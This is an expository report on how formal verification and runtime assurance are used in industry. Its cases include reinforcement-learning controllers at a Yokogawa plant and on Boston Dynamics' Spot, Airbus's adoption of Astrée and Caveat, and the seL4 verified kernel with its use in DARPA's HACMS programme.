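Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in March 2023 that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its reinforcement learning controller (Yokogawa, 2023). The controller works two valves on a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It has to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and make the most of waste heat. Conventional automatic control had failed at this, so operators set the valves by hand. The controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 and then, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of a year. Yokogawa reports 40% less steam use than under manual control.

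Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced the algorithm in stages. It first learned on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed its suggestions into the control system by hand, and it got direct control of the valves only later. If something goes wrong, the staff can stop the algorithm and return to normal operation, and the plant has separate safety instrumentation. During the 35 days, several operators rang a manager to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute helped to develop the algorithm, credits its reliability to a reward function that incorporates knowledge of process control.

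A proof that the column never overfills would have been fairly simple. An engineer who knows the greatest possible inflow and the outflow through a fully open valve can work out how much headroom the controller must leave. If the level can rise by 2 cm a minute and the valve takes three minutes to open, the controller has to start opening it at least 6 cm below the limit. A proof about the butadiene's purity would be much harder, because purity depends on temperatures and mixtures all the way up the column. Yokogawa had a simulator, but a simulator good enough for training may still have no known limit on its error.

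A method was therefore available for the most obvious accident, but it would have added little, because safety instrumentation, normally separate sensors and shut-off valves, protects the plant whatever the learned controller does. Of the five cases, this one most clearly supports the low-demand reading.

According to the later, undated account, the controller is still in routine use and keeps the level within 5% of its target. The account is a supplier's story about a satisfied customer, and it includes a plant employee's statement that the controller is 100% reliable. But it is the best evidence that a learned controller can become an ordinary part of a factory without a proof.

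### Spot

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. The company's *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* explains that Spot used to plan its steps with model predictive control, which uses a model of the robot to predict the results of possible movements and picks the best. Spot ran dozens of these predictions at once, each with a different pattern of steps, and scored them to select one. A neural network trained in more than a million simulations now makes that selection, and a single predictive controller carries out the chosen steps.

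Boston Dynamics bases its confidence on testing and describes no separate component that blocks the network's outputs. Engineers compared the new policy with the old software in hundreds of simulated scenarios, such as increasingly slippery floors. They then put it on an internal fleet of robots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week over stairs, varied floors and simulated weather. When the simulator could reproduce a robot's fall, they added the fall to the training or test scenarios.

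This works because falls are common enough to count. The old controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls. If the average was 400 hours, the fleet would have about five falls a week, or 50 in ten weeks. A policy that halves the rate would have about 25 in the same period, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. A fall usually leads to a repair or takes up an operator's time, so the company can tolerate falls while it learns from them.

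Proving that Spot will not fall would have been very hard. Boston Dynamics turned to learning because its engineers could not easily observe or model every floor condition. Its example is a robot stepping over the rim of a container onto a surface that may be wet or greasy. A proof would need bounds on those conditions. The braking car could assume the worst road and slow down, but on a slippery enough floor no step is safe, so a robot that assumed the worst would stand still. Of the five cases, infeasibility explains this one most naturally. A narrower guarantee, such as never walking into a person the sensors have detected, would be more realistic.

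More recent work relies more on learning. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes research policies that ran the robot at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller. The researchers measured the difference between data from the simulator and the real robot, and adjusted the simulator to reduce it. This improves the simulator, but a close match on recorded data doesn't limit how large the error can be on a floor that isn't in the data.

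### Runtime assurance

Several of these systems have a simpler controller that can take over from the learned one. This is the basic idea of runtime assurance. Its classic form is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Simplex follows the same steps as the black-box version that Ammann recommends. The untrusted controller proposes a command, a monitor checks whether the trusted fallback could still recover afterwards, and a switch either passes the command on or hands control to the fallback. Once the fallback has brought the machine well inside its limits, the untrusted controller may resume.

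The two versions differ in how the monitor checks that recovery is possible. The black-box version checks this while the machine runs, whereas Sha used a Lyapunov function to find in advance a set of states from which the fallback always succeeds. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If every state below a certain value of the function is safe, a machine that starts below that value stays safe under the fallback. Sha's version of Simplex therefore does rest on a proof about a model.

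A monitor must switch to the fallback early enough to allow for how far conditions can worsen before the fallback takes effect. Suppose chilled water must not go above 45°F, it can warm by at most 0.2°F a minute, and the fallback takes ten minutes to bring another chiller into operation. If the monitor checks every five minutes, it has to allow for 15 minutes of warming, or 3°F, so it must switch at 42°F. If it switches only when the water reaches 45°F, the water could rise to 47°F before the other chiller is running.

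The monitors in the cooling systems intervened late. Google's moved the plant to a neutral state after the learned controller had violated a constraint. The Trane system handed control back when a violation exceeded a tolerable amount or when no permitted action was left, and someone then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. Such monitors limit how long a problem lasts but do not prevent it. That may be enough for limits that protect comfort.

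An override amounts to an unproven shield if it blocks or replaces an action in advance because of the action's predicted effects. The Trane system's filter on predicted sensor readings meets this definition. A fixed range for a valve setting does not, because it involves no prediction, and neither does an operator with a stop button.

A company that uses an unproven shield has chosen a substitute for formal safe reinforcement learning, not partly adopted it. The shield lacks an environment model and an argument that the fallback always succeeds, which are the parts that take the most work. Using one does make later adoption easier, because a proven component could replace it without any change to the learned policy, and the hardware and most of the software would stay the same.

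Aviation has a standard for such designs, F3269, which ASTM International published for drones in 2017 and broadened in 2021 to cover aircraft in general. It covers functions too complex to assure by the usual methods, which would include a neural network. The designer surrounds the function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and builds those parts to the level of assurance that the aircraft requires. Developers can meet that level through conventional design reviews and tests, without a mathematical proof. The standard makes a proof less necessary by giving manufacturers another way to argue that an aircraft with a learned controller is safe. A recovery function is still an obvious candidate for a proof, since it is small and its job is clear.

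### Possible counterexamples

The strongest evidence against the claim of non-use would be a product whose maker relies on a proof that its learned controller is safe. Three candidates come close.

ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too near. Its designers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, with probabilities for how the two aircraft might move, a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. A computer then used dynamic programming, working backwards to find the penalty for every instruction in every state, and stored the results in a table used in flight. The calculation is much like the one behind a shield.

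Jeannin and colleagues worked out, for each instruction, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it will keep clear of the other aircraft. They checked the result with a theorem prover and compared it with the real table. In some states the table's advice fell outside the proven safe region, which gave the developers specific cases to examine. So formal methods could be used to check at least part of what an important controller does, and to find faults in it.

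ACAS X is only a partial counterexample to the claim that formal safe reinforcement learning cannot scale. Its optimiser had the model's probabilities from the start, so the system did not learn by trial and error, although a reinforcement learning agent trained on the same model for long enough should arrive at much the same table. The public case for the system's safety also relied mainly on simulated encounters and flight tests, with the proof as an extra check. Still, the proof counts against the broader claim that proofs are impossible for optimised controllers.

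Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, comes closer to relying on formal rules in a product. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driving. The best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to react. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the reaction time is one second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Many drivers keep about two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 metres at that speed. A manufacturer can shorten the gap by assuming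 that the front car brakes less hard, but then the proof no longer covers a front car that brakes harder than that.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every driver follows the rules, the kinds of collision the rules cover will not happen. Mobileye says it has built the rules into its driving systems. In 2016 its researchers also proposed letting reinforcement learning choose what a car tries to do, such as overtake or give way, while a separate planner that does not learn enforces hard safety constraints. If a car on sale works that way, formal safe reinforcement learning has arguably reached routine use. But the 2016 proposal doesn't establish what runs in a production car. Nor does the proof establish that the software follows the rules or that the cameras correctly measure the distance between cars.

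The remaining candidate is a commercial filter from 3Laws, which sells safety software for mobile robots based on control barrier functions. Aaron Ames, the first author of the barrier-function review, co-founded the firm. The software runs on top of the customer's existing controller, and most mobile robots navigate by conventional methods, so sales are weak evidence about learned policies. A customer would also need a control-invariant set for its own robot to have a proof of safety. The product is better evidence of demand, since some customers must want a safety filter enough to pay for it.

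### Cases that never reach the public record

This evidence depends on what developers choose to publish. A company that worked on a shield for a year and gave up because the model grew too large would leave the same public record as one that never considered it. Only the first case would support the view that formal methods cannot scale. Luo and colleagues are unusual in explaining why they had no guarantee, but they do not say whether they tried any particular formal method.

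Looking only at fielded controllers introduces a more serious bias. In the two cooling systems, on the balloons and at the chemical plant, a fallback or a human supervisor was ready to step in. When Spot falls, somebody can usually pick it up. A company can do without a proof under these conditions, so fielded controllers tend to meet them. If a learned controller would be too dangerous to use without a proof, and nobody can supply one, it stays in the laboratory and never appears in a survey like this. The five cases therefore make low demand for proofs look more common than it would across all the tasks for which people might want a learned controller. A fairer sample would include projects that companies abandoned and applications that regulators turned down, but companies have little reason to publish either.

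## How Astrée and program proof entered Airbus flight software

According to the adoption-lag reading, formal methods take decades to get from research into industry. Airbus is a good test of this because its engineers and their research collaborators published dates, program sizes and running times. Airbus adopted two formal-methods tools in the early 2000s. Astrée analyses a complete flight-control program and proves that certain kinds of error cannot occur in it. Caveat helps engineers prove that a single function does what its specification requires.

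### Abstract interpretation

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by computing with sets that contain all the possible values of its variables. The analysis therefore misses no errors of the kinds it covers, but the sets usually also contain values that never occur, which can cause false alarms.

Suppose a program has ten messages to send. It keeps two numbers, *sent*, which starts at 0, and *left*, which starts at 10. While *sent* is below 10, the program sends a message, adds 1 to *sent* and subtracts 1 from *left*. After this loop, it divides 100 by *left* + 1. On a real run, *left* finishes at 0, so the program divides by 1 without error.

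The simplest abstraction keeps one interval for each variable. At the top of the loop, the analyser starts with *sent* in [0, 0] and *left* in [10, 10]. After one pass the intervals are [0, 1] and [9, 10], and after two they are [0, 2] and [8, 10]. A long loop could need millions of passes, so the analyser uses widening, in which a bound that keeps moving jumps to infinity. (Astrée tries a list of finite thresholds first.) This puts *sent* in [0, ∞) and *left* in (−∞, 10]. The analyser can bring *sent* back to [0, 10] because the loop stops at 10, but the loop never tests *left*, so the lower bound of *left* stays at minus infinity. The interval for *left* therefore includes −1, which would make the divisor zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero.

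This alarm is false. It arises because intervals don't record how the two variables are related. A finer abstraction, the octagon, does so by also keeping limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. The sum *sent* + *left* is 10 before the loop, and each pass adds 1 to *sent* and subtracts 1 from *left*, so the sum is still 10 afterwards. Since *sent* is 10 when the loop ends, *left* must be 0. This removes the alarm and proves that the division is safe on every run.

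The computing time for octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, so each operation on 10,000 variables would take on the order of a trillion steps. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, the main early paper on Astrée, Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003) avoided this by using 2,600 small octagons with about four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result.

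Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe a similar alarm they met in practice in *Astrée* (2007). The program they analysed reads runs of entries from a long table. A run could start as late as position 1,117 and could contain up to 342 entries, so interval analysis could not rule out a read at position 1,458, although the real data ended at 1,118. The late runs were in fact short, and the program never read past the end. The engineers had Astrée analyse each of the 52 possible runs separately, so that an octagon could capture the link between start and length. The alarm disappeared only after Astrée's developers had also improved how intervals and octagons exchange information.

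The neural network verification tools that compute bounds layer by layer work on the same principle.

### From the theory to the A340

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation between 1976 and 1979. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, work on Astrée began in Paris in November 2001. Airbus was planning a very large aircraft at the time. Mauborgne, one of Astrée's developers, describes the cost of testing that aircraft's software as the problem to solve in the slides *ASTRÉE*. Cousot (2007) said in a talk that the program in the primary flight-control computer had 130,000 lines in the first version of the A340, 250,000 in the second and a million in the A380.

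Existing analysers could handle large programs but gave too many false alarms. An engineer has to investigate each one, and Blanchet and colleagues estimated that this would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They therefore set out to build a very precise analyser for one family of programs. They started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They traced a few alarms to their cause, refined the analyser and ran it again. A single refinement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms.

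Many of the early alarms concerned counters. A counter that records events could eventually exceed the largest number the computer can store. But these programs count an event at most once per clock tick, and flight time is limited. The developers added an abstraction that compares each counter with the number of ticks so far. The user must supply the maximum number of ticks, which Delmas and Souyris set at 3.6 million, or ten hours if the clock ticks every 10 milliseconds.

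Digital filters, which smooth noisy signals, needed some new mathematics. A typical filter computes each output from the previous two:

x′ = a·x − b·y + t

Here x is the last output, y is the one before it, and t depends on the input. Suppose a is 1.5, b is 0.7 and t lies between −1 and 1. If the analyser has established only that x and y lie between −M and M, the next output could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1. That is more than twice M, so the interval grows on every pass and never settles, although the real filter is stable. Blanchet and colleagues found a combination of the two outputs that does stay within a limit:

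x² − a·x·y + b·y² ≤ k

They proved that if this inequality holds before a step, it also holds afterwards. The proof requires that b is between 0 and 1, a² is less than 4b, and k is at least (T / (1 − √b))², where T is the largest possible size of t. In the example, k is about 37.5, so if the filter starts at zero, its output stays between about −13.8 and 13.8. The real analysis also allows for rounding errors, which can be large. École Normale Supérieure gives a short program that subtracts x − 1 from x + 1 for a very large x and prints 134,217,728 instead of 2.

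These refinements reduced false alarms on a 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the A340's primary flight-control software, also 132,000 lines, with no false alarms. École Normale Supérieure describes this as the first time anyone had reached zero on software of this kind.

Larger programs followed. In 2005 David Monniaux, one of Astrée's developers, reported on two more fly-by-wire programs in *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*. Airbus engineers then ran the tool on a control program themselves and described the results in the paper by Delmas and Souyris and in their companion paper, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) summarized the results for the whole family of Airbus control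 programs.

| Source | Lines of C | Running time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 11 (3 on some versions) |
| École Normale Supérieure, A340, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 |
| *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, 2005 | 70,000 | 1 h | 0 |
| *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, 2005 | 380,000 | 10 h 30 min | 0 |
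| Souyris and Delmas, 2007 | 200,000 | about 6 h | 0 after tuning |
| *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*, 2012 | up to 1 million | a few hours | 0 |

All of these ran on ordinary computers. The line counts are only roughly comparable, because some authors counted lines before the compiler preprocessed the code and others counted them afterward.

### When Airbus began to use Astrée routinely

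The sources disagree about when Airbus began using Astrée. École Normale Supérieure dates operational use to the end of 2004, just before the A380's first flight in April 2005. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, claims that Airbus has used it in development since 2003.

Airbus's own engineers date Astrée's industrial use later. In 2007 Delmas and Souyris wrote that the next step could be to give the tool to software development teams, which would require an industrial version with lasting support. In 2009 *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, still listed Astrée among the techniques that Airbus was validating for future projects. AbsInt's licence dates from December of that year. In 2018 *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reported that Airbus was using Astrée industrially.

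The engineers were best placed to know what the development teams were doing, so the 2004 work was probably closer to a trial on production code than to routine use. Routine use began between 2009 and 2018.

### Caveat and unit proof

Caveat, which the French atomic energy commission developed, reached Airbus's development teams much sooner. Souyris and colleagues date its industrial use to 2002, three years after Airbus published its first research results with the tool. (Correnson's 2017 slides, *From 80% to 99%*, give 2005.) Caveat replaced unit tests, in which engineers run one function at a time on chosen inputs and check the outputs against the function's detailed requirements.

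For a unit proof, an engineer writes those requirements as logical formulas while designing the software. Once a programmer has written the function, Caveat works backwards through the code from the required result to find the condition that must hold at the start. A theorem prover then tries to prove that the condition always holds, sometimes with a person's help.

Suppose a function must never return more than 100. It returns 100 if its input x is above 90, and x + 10 otherwise. The first case meets the requirement because 100 is not more than 100. In the second, x + 10 must be at most 100, so x must be at most 90, and the program takes this branch only when it is. The requirement therefore holds for every input. A tester would try a few values around 90 and have to assume that the function also works for the others.

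The requirements can describe everything the function should do, so a unit proof can establish far more about it than Astrée does. But people have to write the requirements, and the proof of one function relies on a simplified stand-in for every other function it calls. If a programmer has misunderstood what one of those functions does, the proof can succeed despite the error. Airbus was working on proofs about groups of functions to catch such mistakes.

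*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how Airbus introduced unit proof for a critical application on the A380. Airbus wanted a method that ordinary developers could use and that would replace expensive tests rather than add to them. The proofs covered about 30,000 lines of code, and only the design phase and the unit checks had to change. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that replacing tests with formal verification was worthwhile at both Airbus and Dassault, another aircraft maker, because it saved time whenever engineers had to repeat the checks.

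Even so, the method spread slowly inside Airbus. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues wrote that the company had introduced program proof and static analysis "here and there", with limited effect on efficiency. Engineers still wrote most designs informally and then spent a lot of effort preparing inputs for the proof tools. Verification made up about 70% of development costs. Airbus was replacing the obsolete tool Caveat with Frama-C and building a process that generates most of the proof inputs automatically. About 90% of the code in its first projects could be verified by unit proof, and about 90% of those proofs needed no help beyond some hints about loops. But 16 years after the first industrial use, Brahmi and colleagues still considered completely formal development "not quite tractable" for most avionics software, even though Airbus wanted the method and had the specialists.

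### Certification credit

Airliner software has to satisfy a standard called DO-178. The version in force in 2002, DO-178B, dated from 1992 and recognised reviews, analyses and tests as ways of checking software. To get certification credit for unit proofs, Airbus had to persuade the authorities that a proof could replace a test.

Airbus first had to qualify the tool, Caveat, by running it on representative examples and showing that it gave the expected answers. This is a much lighter requirement than proving Caveat correct.

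Coverage was harder to demonstrate. Testers can measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties someone wrote down, so a function might also do something that no property mentions. Airbus used further proofs and reviews to argue that its properties described each function completely. It also needed extra checks to show that compilation had not introduced an error, because Caveat works on the C source code and the aircraft runs the compiled program.

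The authorities accepted the argument, so formal methods could earn certification credit before the standard had any rules for them. According to Moy and colleagues, the industry began to revise DO-178B in 2005, partly to accommodate formal verification. The new version, DO-178C, appeared in 2011 along with DO-333, its supplement on formal methods. Souyris and colleagues describe a draft of the supplement that defines formal methods and explains under what conditions they can meet each of the standard's objectives, though some testing remains compulsory. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 cites Airbus's use of Caveat on the A380 as an example.

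The written rules therefore followed the practice by about nine years. Airbus went ahead without them, but as the first user it had to build the whole argument itself, which a smaller company might not have managed.

Astrée has a smaller role in certification. Brahmi and colleagues list several analysers whose results count towards certification, including tools for memory use and running time. They describe Astrée as in use "prior to certification", which suggests that Airbus runs it for its own assurance and satisfies the authorities in other ways, so a company can evidently want a proof that doesn't count towards certification.

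### What made the transfer possible

Astrée's developers chose programs that were unusually easy to analyse. The code allocated no memory while running, no function called itself, and programmers used pointers only to pass data to functions. Each program repeated a single cycle of reading its inputs, computing, writing its outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. A generator produced most of the code from control engineers' diagrams, so the same small operations appeared repeatedly.

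Airbus had its own reasons for using this style, and Blanchet and colleagues could not ask for any change to the way it produced its code. They had to adapt the analyser instead. Omohundro's argument that engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify only partly fits this case, because Airbus had already built such a system before the proof tool came along.

Repeating the process greatly reduced the number of alarms in the 200,000-line program that Airbus's engineers analysed. The first run gave 467. Many came from one synchronisation routine that greatly widened the computed ranges of variables. In one chain of calculations, its first use made a range about 200 times wider, and its second widened the result by an even larger factor. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so they sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who added an option that reduced the total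 to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a routine that divides by the gap between neighbouring entries in a table. The gap is never zero, but Astrée could not infer this from the intervals. The total fell to 11 after the engineers added one hint that made Astrée consider each table position separately.

At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware readings were both at least 25, then read them again to divide by their sum. The readings could change between the check and the division, so the divisor could in principle be zero.

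Delmas and Souyris concluded that a tool like Astrée requires a one-to-one relationship between supplier and customer. The customer has to reveal how its programs work and provide examples, and the supplier has to keep adapting the analyser as those programs change. Souyris and Delmas add that users need not be experts but must understand the principles behind the tool.

Programs outside the original family were much harder to analyse. ANR, the French national research agency, funded an extension of Astrée for software in which several tasks run at once. After four years, the extension could analyse an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines, but it still raised many alarms. By 2018, Brahmi and colleagues considered it mature enough to use on a large set of such programs.

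The choice of property mattered at least as much as the choice of programs. Every C program should avoid dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. These rules come with the programming language, so nobody has to write a specification. The user supplies only a very small environment model, consisting of the possible range of each input and the maximum number of clock ticks.

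A company that makes learned controllers could reproduce most of these conditions. A robot maker, for example, could write its safety filter in a restricted style, use it on one family of robots and work closely with researchers. But it would have to specify the safety property itself, and "never hit a person" requires a definition of a hit and a model of how the robot and the person move. The direct equivalent of Astrée's result would be a proof that the controller's code never crashes, which would not rule out the robot hitting something.

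### What Airbus proved

Souyris and Delmas state that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. If a programmer reversed a sign, so that the aircraft pitched down when the pilot pulled back, Astrée would raise no alarm as long as every number stayed within range. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay within the ranges the engineers supplied.

Airbus used separate tools for some other risks. They compute upper bounds on the program's running time, its use of memory and its rounding errors. Caveat's proofs would catch the reversed sign if it contradicted a function's written requirements, but not if the requirements contained the same mistake. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program satisfies its requirements. (The seL4 kernel, a much smaller program, got a proof of functional correctness that year.)

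Airbus also kept testing on real hardware. DO-178 requires some of these tests. When an aircraft is new, its flight computers are new too, and software tests help find defects in them. Souyris and colleagues saw this as a reason not to let proofs replace too many tests.

### How long it took

The length of the delay depends on where the count begins and ends. The table gives approximate years for Astrée.

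| Counting from | First A340 proof (November 2003) | First use on A380 code (end of 2004) | Commercial licence (December 2009) | Airbus reports industrial use (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousots' 1977 paper | 26 | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| Start of work on Astrée (November 2001) | 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| First A340 proof (November 2003) | – | 1 | 6 | 14 |

The last column is an upper limit, because 2018 is the date of the report and routine use may have begun years earlier. The spread is similar for Caveat, which entered industrial use in 2002, 33 years after Hoare's 1969 paper on the logic behind it but only three years after Airbus first published results with the tool.

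The long adoption times include years when the method was still being developed. When Blanchet and colleagues used the octagon abstraction in 2003, it was still new, and they had to invent another for filters. Before that, an engineer who wanted a proof for a complete flight-control program would have faced thousands of false alarms. Such proofs were impractical with the tools available in 2000, but a small team was able to build better tools in two years once it had a customer with a pressing problem.

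This history makes non-use weak evidence that a method can never work at scale. It also weakens the adoption-lag reading, because much of the delay before 2001 was unfinished research, which is what non-use would indicate on the infeasibility reading. Only the eight to sixteen years between the start of work on Astrée and its routine use look like slow adoption.

Formal safe reinforcement learning is about eight years old, which is a short time if its first papers are comparable to the Cousots' theory, but fairly long if they are comparable to the start of work on Astrée. Shields already have working software libraries, as Astrée did early on. They mainly lack the work that took Astrée from 1,200 false alarms to none on a customer's own program. A shield produces the equivalent of a false alarm when it blocks a safe action because its model is too conservative, and removing these errors for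 one manufacturer's machine could take similarly patient collaboration.

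## How seL4 went from proof to use

In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a proof of functional correctness for seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The proof shows that the program does everything its specification says and nothing the specification forbids. This is a much stronger result than Astrée's proof that Airbus software has no run-time errors. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that they believed the seL4 proof was the first of its kind for a complete general-purpose kernel. Less than eight years later, an autonomous helicopter with seL4 and a pilot on board kept flying during a deliberate cyberattack.

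### What the proof shows

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel with very few jobs, which are to share out processor time, separate the memory of different programs, pass messages between them and check their permissions. Everything else, including the software that operates a camera or a network card, runs as an ordinary program. In 2009 the seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, in which programmers write the processor's instructions directly.

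The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and programmers compile and run the C code. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step.

The scheduler, which chooses the next program thread to run, shows how the descriptions differ. The abstract specification allows it to pick any thread that is ready, or to leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code implements this search with pointers and arrays.

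To connect two descriptions, the team proved that every step of the more detailed one matches a step that the more abstract one allows. Write s for a state of the detailed description, σ for a state of the abstract one, and R(σ, s) for the statement that they describe the same situation. The proof has to establish that

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

Suppose threads A and B are ready, A has the higher priority, and D is waiting for a message. The scheduler in the executable specification picks A, which the abstract specification allows. If a stale queue entry made it pick D, no step in the abstract specification would match and the proof would fail. The C code matches the executable specification, which matches the abstract one, so the C code also matches the abstract one.

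Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. One example is that every backward link in a list points to the right element. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and for each had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks it.

The theorem covers anything that programs running on the kernel might do, including malicious behaviour. So no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

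In 2009 one of those assumptions was that the compiler translates C into machine code correctly. The team tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed. The cause was the instructions for arranging compiled code in memory, which relied on how their usual compiler behaved and weren't covered by any proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a better solution, a tool that checks the machine code against the C code one function at a time. The tool confirmed a match for every function in the original proof when the compiler optimised the code moderately, and for 214 of 266 functions at the higher level the team normally used. The moderate setting typically makes the kernel 15% to 25% slower.

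Later proofs addressed security. A program on seL4 can affect an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. A designer hands out capabilities according to a policy, which might let camera software send messages to the navigation software but not write to its memory. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by the seL4 team, explains the two main results. Integrity means that no program can change data unless the policy allows it. Confidentiality means that no program can learn about another without permission. The confidentiality proof needs a more restricted configuration and doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

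### What the proof assumes

The team still has to trust the hardware, the handwritten assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. According to the seL4 project's website, developers still test the verified kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

The hardware assumption has already failed at least once. On one development board, the kernel frequently received interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) that it had switched off. This was impossible in the model, so the code for handling it looked useless. Klein and colleagues explain that they could add the fault to the model with a small change and then prove that the kernel responds properly. This was possible because somebody had noticed the fault and it was easy to describe exactly, which is harder to do for a worn brake or a greasy floor.

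The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede in their 2009 paper that the proof does not guarantee the behaviour that users expect. Few users could check the abstract specification, which is 4,900 lines long. The integrity theorem helps because users can judge whether they want "no program changes data without permission" much more easily than they can judge the whole specification.

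### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues published a breakdown of the effort in 2014. Some of the figures come from weekly records and others are estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the executable specification to C | 3 |
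| Proof for a faster way to pass messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Comparison of C with machine code | 2 |
| Formal description of system configurations, with proof | 2 |

The work on seL4 took about 31 person-years in total, of which 22.7 went into the kernel and its original correctness proof. In 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

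The integrity proof took relatively little effort because the team could prove the property for the abstract specification and then use the existing proof to extend it to the C code. They estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long. Confidentiality took more work, partly because a specification that allows any ready thread to run also allows a kernel that picks the thread based on a secret. The team first had to remove such choices from the specification.

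They also estimate that repeating the work for a new kernel would take eight person-years, six of them for the proof, compared with four for a similar kernel built in the ordinary way. By their figures, seL4 cost $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, even though that level requires less proof. A customer who already pays for that level might therefore save money with a proof, but one who is satisfied with ordinary testing would pay about twice as much.

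The extra money paid for a proof that found defects testing had missed. Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a second type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The effort needed to verify later changes varied widely. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding a system call that combines several existing ones took a day, plus less than a week for the proof. But adding a new kind of capability, which the kernel creates and deletes during message passing, broke assumptions throughout the proof. That change affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to verify again.

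Having to produce a new proof every time developers retrain a learned controller would be a serious problem. Shields and barrier filters avoid this because their proofs do not refer to the learned policy. But if the machine changes, for example if new brakes alter the environment model, engineers have to recompute the shield or revise the barrier function.

### From the proof to the helicopter

The first large practical trial came through the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed a programme there to protect military vehicles from hackers, and in *The HACMS program* (2017) they write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the agency's decision to fund it. In this case, finished proofs created demand for more verification work.

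The programme worked with a small quadcopter and with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The programme first gave professional penetration testers, the Red Team, six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer. In 2013 they compromised the helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

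In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors, and proved that the software ignores commands without valid credentials. The Red Team then spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed. This version did not yet use seL4, so seL4 did not contribute to that result.

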